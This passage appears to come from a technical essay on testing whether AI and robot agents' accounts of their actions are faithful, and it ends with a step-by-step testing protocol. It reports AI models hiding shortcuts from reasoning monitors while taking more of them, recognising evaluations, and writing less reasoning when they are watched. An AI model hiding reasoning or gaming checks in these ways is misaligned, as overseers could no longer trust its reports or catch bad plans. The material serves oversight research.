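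The study should measure reactions in later trials too, because early reactions can mislead. The reason given in the firefighting game had little effect at first and a larger one later, whereas in Rosenthal and Carter's study the effect of an explanation faded over repeated trials. The study should also include a group that hears no account and one that hears an empty account, such as "I stopped because I had to stop". At the end, participants should rate the robot and its accounts separately and say what they think makes it stop. Their answers would show whether they had noticed that an account was false.

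Several published studies contain parts of this design:

| Study | Varied whether the action was right | Varied whether the account was true | Measured behaviour or prediction | Tested later trials without accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | yes, by classifier accuracy | yes | labels changed | no |
| Kaufman and colleagues | no, always right | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | yes, by robot ability | no | verdicts followed | no |
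| Edmonds and colleagues | no, everyone saw one success and one failure | no | predictions | yes |

Papenmeier and colleagues come closest, although they studied tweets and used random words as false explanations. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful model for the later trials. Its design has four rounds in which a real robot arm repeatedly fails to pick up, carry or place objects. The robot's explanations either stay equally detailed or get shorter from round to round.

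The full study would need far more people than most of these experiments had. If each participant made one later decision, and a true account raised the share of good decisions from 55% to 70%, the study would need about 80 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 15-point difference in that effect between right and wrong actions would take about 320 people per group. Groups in the experiments of Papenmeier, Wang, Edmonds and Webb had between 18 and about 32 people. Having each person make many crossings would reduce the number needed, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

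## Designing checks for more capable agents

Listeners often can't detect a false account themselves, so they depend on testers. But many tests rely on limits that newer models are outgrowing. Replacing a reasoning trace reveals little about reasoning that the robot never wrote down, and a judge model is unreliable once training has taught the robot to satisfy it. Most of the evidence comes from language models without bodies, but it matters for robots because engineers build VLAs from pretrained models of the same kind.

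### Reasoning that is not written down

A network can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that models get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in, as a person does with a hard sum. If a task is hard enough, a model therefore has to do some of its reasoning in text. As models become able to do more in a single step, they need to write down less.

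The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how common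 such omissions are in ordinary use.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a reasoning trace when the pretrained model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better, or when its architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model's trace is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

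Developers can make traces less informative without meaning to, because the main aim of pretraining is better prediction. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintentional.

### Finding tasks that need the trace

The best response is to test traces on tasks that the agent can't do without them. Emmons and others at Google DeepMind found that language models' traces are more faithful when the task requires them (cited in METR, 2025). *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor.

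The tester finds such tasks by running each candidate with the agent's own trace, with no trace, and with meaningless filler of the same length. The invented results below show how many of 100 errands the delivery robot completes.

| Errand | Own trace | No trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a person | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Get round a blocked pavement | 90 | 81 | 84 |
| Deliver six parcels in an order that meets five written conditions | 84 | 22 | 31 |

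Only the parcel errand depends heavily on the trace's content. Filler raises success there by nine errands, probably because it gives the network extra steps of computation, while the other 53 added successes depend on the content. DeepThinkVLA's tasks in the TRUST experiments would have failed this screening because the robot did at least as well without a trace.

The filler condition may become more important as models grow. Although filler did not help Chen and colleagues' small robot-arm model, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that 500 counting tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 points, from a baseline of 77%. If a tester only deleted Astra's trace, any drop in performance could therefore come from losing the extra computation, and the tester could wrongly attribute it to losing the reasoning.

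The same analysis shows how to track over time what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. It estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model, working this way, succeeds at it half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. For Astra it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on assuming that Astra would fail very long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a fit to the existing short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes after the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

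The ability to solve problems without a trace is also uneven. Without one, Astra answered every question that required following a chain of lookups, but solved only 31% of sudokus. A robot developer should therefore measure the share solved without a trace separately for each kind of errand, and again for each new version. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks the leading laboratories to publish how this ability changes with perplexity. Robot makers could publish the same figures for the models they build on.

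Making the errand harder doesn't help testers check the actions that matter most for safety. Braking for a person, for example, is quick and doesn't require written reasoning, however hard the errand is. The tester has to change the scene to check such actions.

### Robot models that reason in vectors

Some robot models have no trace to read. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1, then subtask 2" covers many short sequences of movement and is only weakly connected to the one needed now.

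Their model instead represents its intermediate reasoning as a small set of vectors, called continuous thoughts, which it never turns into text. It generates them one after another, compresses them into a shared code, and uses that code throughout the next stretch of movement. During training, a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first one's, must predict the correct movement from the same code. The researchers call this self-verification. It tests whether another network can use the reasoning, but it doesn't show a person what the reasoning is.

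On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar simulated tasks, the design had an average success rate of 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. Most of the gain came from scenes with objects in new places, where success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and from changed goals, where it rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. On two real robots, the model completed subtasks 40.4% and 26.3% more often than π0.5. These results give developers who care mostly about performance a good reason to adopt such a design.

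A tester can transplant vectors from one run into another, but can't rewrite one from "person ahead" to "path clear". The tester gives the robot two instructions in the same starting scene, then runs it on the first instruction with the vectors from the second. If the arm does the second task, the vectors mediate the instruction's effect on the movement. The main version of this model has no separate route that lets individual movements bypass the shared vectors, although the images and the instruction still reach the movement directly. A successful transplant would show that the vectors affect the movement, but not what they represent. Any account in words would have to come from somewhere else, so testers should treat it as an after-the-fact explanation.

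### Training against the check

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

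Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the signs. It would then have mentioned 89 of 100 shortcuts at the start and 80 of 126 at the end, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and thought the behaviour was improving, although the model was taking more of them.

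This was one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has made a similar commitment for its leading reasoning models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI is also concerned about harmless-looking goals such as shorter or more readable traces, because optimizing for these could also stop the trace from reflecting the model's actual reasoning.

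There is also a reasonable case for training on consistency checks. A passenger can't use an account that contradicts the car's path, and using Pinocchio's verdicts as a training reward more than doubled the share of fully consistent outputs. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that rewarding a model according to a monitor of its reasoning could make it both more capable and better aligned, provided the optimization was light. A model penalized for mentioning shortcuts can most easily avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them, whereas a planner that writes "yield" and speeds up can satisfy a consistency reward by slowing down, which is what the developer wants.

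An agent rewarded for its accounts can satisfy that reward by writing "proceed", or something else too vague to contradict. The risk is smaller when the reward compares the account with an independent record, such as a simulator's list of objects, than when it depends on a judge model's rating of how convincing the text is. Developers should never lower the reward because an account reveals an embarrassing cause. If a delivery robot loses reward for writing "I stopped for the painted line", it will probably learn to write that it stopped for a person instead.

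Developers should keep some checks out of training, whatever they choose to reward. A second judge that reads the same text is a weak choice, because an account that passes one judge will often pass another. Removing objects and adding cues are better checks because they measure what the robot does. Suppose training raises the delivery robot's score on the rewarded check from 60% to 90%, but the share of accounts that pass a removal test rises only from 55% to 57%. Most of the gain then comes from accounts getting better at passing the judge. Developers must also avoid using the reserved checks to choose between versions of the robot, because picking the best of 20 versions by those scores has an effect like mild training on the checks.

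### When the agent recognises a test

In one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. These observations alone are weak evidence that either model acted differently, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. OpenAI reported a more directly relevant finding, that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Telling an agent that it is being monitored can therefore change the reasoning that the check is meant to examine.

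None of these results involved a robot. But a robot doesn't need a concept of a test to behave differently in one, because unusual images may be enough to change its behaviour. Alpamayo reported imaginary speed bumps in CARLA, whose scenes look unlike its training footage, and an inpainted pavement may have a texture that no camera produces. If the robot responds to that texture, its behaviour in the edited scenes would be weak evidence of how it behaves on the street.

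A tester can measure how recognisable the edits are by training a small classifier on the robot's internal values to predict whether a scene was edited to remove a person or never contained one. The comparison scenes should not be the originals of the edited scenes, because the classifier could then succeed by detecting the person. With equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy near 50% means that the classifier could not tell the two kinds apart. An accuracy of 95% means that the robot has the information it would need to treat edited scenes differently, but does not show that it treats them differently. The tester should also remove hints from the text inputs, including any mention of an evaluation.

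The other response is to check the robot during ordinary work. Its logs contain natural comparisons, such as the same doorway with and without a person in it. A tester can also leave a real cardboard box on the usual route, which requires no image editing. These comparisons are less controlled than edited scenes because the light and the other pedestrians also differ, but nothing in the images marks them as a test.

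Suppose the delivery robot's account fits its movement in 95% of 400 test runs and 86% of 400 ordinary runs. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 400) ≈ 0.020

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points. That is too large to be chance if the runs are independent, but ordinary streets may just be harder. The tester should match the two sets for traffic, weather and type of manoeuvre before concluding that the robot behaves differently in tests. The length of the trace deserves the same comparison, given what OpenAI found.

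### A separate record for each layer

More capable robots often have several layers of control. A language planner chooses the next subtask, a path planner chooses the route, a motor controller sends commands to the wheels, and a safety system can override them all. The language planner's account may describe the plan accurately but leave out the layer that caused the robot's behaviour. If the trace reads "continue to the crossing" but the safety system stops the robot a metre from a child, the trace correctly reports the plan but doesn't explain why the robot stopped.

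| Layer | Its own record | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language planner | Trace and chosen subtask | Why did the robot leave the main road? |
| Path planner | Possible paths and their scores | Why did it pass the bicycle on the left? |
| Motor controller | Commands, wheel speeds and slip | Why did it slow down on the wet ramp? |
| Safety system | Trigger time and sensor reading | Why did it halt a metre from the child? |

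The tester first lines up the records by time. Suppose the robot stopped 120 times in a day. The planner had decided to stop in 90 cases, the safety system triggered without such a decision in 22, and neither happened in the other 8. The planner's trace can't explain the 30 stops it didn't decide on, however faithful the trace is. For the 8 stops that neither system accounts for, the tester should look for a cause in the motor controller, such as a slipping wheel.

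Timing alone can mislead when two layers issue stop commands at almost the same moment. An investigator can address this by replaying the scene without the person while keeping the planner's output unchanged. If the robot drives on, the person affected it through a lower layer. If it still stops, either the plan or something else in the scene was enough to stop it. A second replay, with the person present and the plan changed to "continue", helps separate these possibilities.

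Wu, Matsushima and Ota describe a mismatch in timescale that creates a related gap in robot arms. If the sentence "pick up the cup" covers eight sequences of movement, it can't explain why the arm twisted in the fifth. An honest answer has to come from the controller's record, which might show that the gripper had begun to slip. HEXAR's separate explainers, one for each module, are a good starting point. But the robot also needs a way to report two layers together when both contributed, and it should say plainly when no layer recorded a reason.

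### Turning internal activity into text

If the reasoning isn't in the trace, a tester can look for it in the network. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. One approach translates a network's internal activity into ordinary text.

A common design uses a second language model as a reader. The tester copies the vector of internal values at some point in the network being tested and inserts it into the reader's input where a word would normally go. The reader is trained to answer questions about vectors for which the right answer is known, such as one taken while the network was processing a sentence about a bicycle. The tester can then ask about vectors whose content is unknown. With a driving model, the tester could take the values from just before the model generates a path and ask the reader what the model has detected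 in the lane.

The reader's answer is also an account, produced by a network that has learned what people tend to say. Given activity from a street scene, it may name a pedestrian because streets usually have pedestrians. A simple control is to give it activity from a similar scene without a pedestrian. Like an attention map, even a correct answer shows only that the information was present in the network. To find out whether the robot used it, the tester has to remove that part of the activity, or the object itself, and see whether the movement changes. The most demanding test of the reader uses robots with a planted cause.

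For now, these tools are most useful for suggesting causes that the account left out. If the reader's output includes a painted line but the robot's account mentions only a person, the line should go on the list of things to remove.

### Training on the reasons of a rule-based planner

All the checks would be easier if robots were designed so that their accounts drove their actions. π0.5's subtasks partly drive its actions, and causal self-talk trains an agent to act on its own messages. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, 2026) want training data to contain the reasons of whatever chose the path, instead of explanations that an onlooker wrote afterwards.

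They use rule-based planners, programs that apply explicit driving rules and can log every step. One planner keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, a second adds rules for changing lanes, and a third generates many possible paths, rejects the unsafe ones and picks the best-scoring. The method has four steps:

1. Run the planners in simulation and choose the one that drives best in each type of situation.
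2. Record its internal state as it selects a path, without altering the computation.
3. Convert the record into text with four parts: the scene, the active safety constraint, the candidates considered and the decision.
4. Train a model with four billion weights to write this text from the camera images, the car's recent motion and the route, and then to write the path.

The data cover 520 scenarios and 77,558 moments. Gao and colleagues trained versions with no reasoning, concise reasoning and detailed reasoning, and scored each on how closely it matched the planner's path. A "miss" is a path whose error exceeds a fixed limit.

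| Cameras | Reasoning | Average error over 3 s (m) | Error at 3 s (m) | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | none | 0.47 | 0.68 | 8.30% |
| Three | concise | 0.28 | 0.52 | 6.90% |
| Three | detailed | 0.26 | 0.49 | 6.40% |
| Eight | none | 0.54 | 0.88 | 10.13% |
| Eight | concise | 0.27 | 0.49 | 6.50% |
| Eight | detailed | 0.26 | 0.46 | 5.99% |

Adding the reasoning cut the average error by 45% with three cameras and by 52% with eight. Concise reasoning produced nearly all of this gain. Detailed reasoning helped slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance because the test set contains only about 78 scenarios.

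Gao and colleagues say that their method makes the reasoning "action-bearing by construction". This is true of the rule-based planner, whose recorded constraints and scores determined its path. The network trained to imitate the planner writes the text before the path, but it can still compute each separately from the images, as in the common-cause diagram, so the claim may not hold for it. The lower error doesn't show that the path depends on the text, because training on traces can improve a robot even when it writes none at run time. Matching a rule-based planner in simulation is also easier than driving on real roads.

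The method offers an unusually good way to test its own claim. The three planners sometimes choose different movements in the same scene, so one set of images can have two accurate traces. A tester could insert each in turn and see whether the network's path changes to match. Substituted text often contradicts the scene, but neither of these traces would.

Another option is to let the rule-based planner drive and use its log as the account. The log then records the actual decision, but the robot is limited by its rules and by how well it detects its surroundings, which Gao and colleagues note makes such planners brittle. The drawback of a learned model that follows its own text closely is that mistakes in the text lead to driving mistakes.

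### A protocol

Before testing an agent, the tester should run the checks on two robots that are identical except that one has a planted cause for its behavior. A check that gives the same result for both is not useful. The tester should also fix the scenes, thresholds and number of runs in advance, and tell the developers as little as possible about the reserved checks.

| Step | What the tester does | Result that counts against the agent |
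|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary logs | Compare unannounced samples of accounts with the scene, the movement and each layer's record | Accounts name things that weren't there, contradict the movement, or credit the planner when another layer acted |
| 2. Need for the trace | Run the same tasks with the trace, without it and with filler | The agent does about as well without the trace, so its reasoning may be elsewhere |
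| 3. Rival causes | Use attention maps, image masks and internal readers to list what else may have mattered | Something the account omits repeatedly ranks above what it names; this is a lead, not yet a failure |
| 4. Removal | Remove the named cause and its rivals, alone and together, alongside placebo edits | The action survives without the named cause and stops only when the tester removes an unnamed one |
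| 5. Added cue | Add something that should not matter but changes the action | The action follows the cue and the account leaves it out |
| 6. Replaced trace | Contradict the trace, or transplant another, with a paraphrase as the control | Changing the meaning moves the action no more than the paraphrase does |
| 7. Questions afterwards | Use the agent's answers, and a second model's, to predict its behaviour in unusual scenes | Its answers mislead, or predict no better than those of a model that only saw the video |
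| 8. Tests against ordinary work | Compare results and trace length in matched conditions | Accounts are less accurate in ordinary work, or the trace changes when the agent has signs of a test |
| 9. Retraining | Repeat the reserved checks on every new version | Scores rise on the checks used in training while the reserved ones stay level or fall |

If the named object was absent, or made no difference even when the tester allowed for other sufficient causes, the account is false in that scene, whatever the later steps show. Failing only the replaced-trace test is less serious. The account may still be true, but people can't count on editing the text to steer the robot, or on reading it to catch a bad plan before the robot acts. Performing well without a trace isn't a fault, and is desirable for braking, but it means the tester has to rely on changing the scene.

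If an agent passes, its accounts can be trusted only for the kinds of scene tested and only for the current version. For the delivery robot, that might mean accepting its accounts of stopping for people in daylight, but still checking those about kerbs, wet ramps and anything it does at night.
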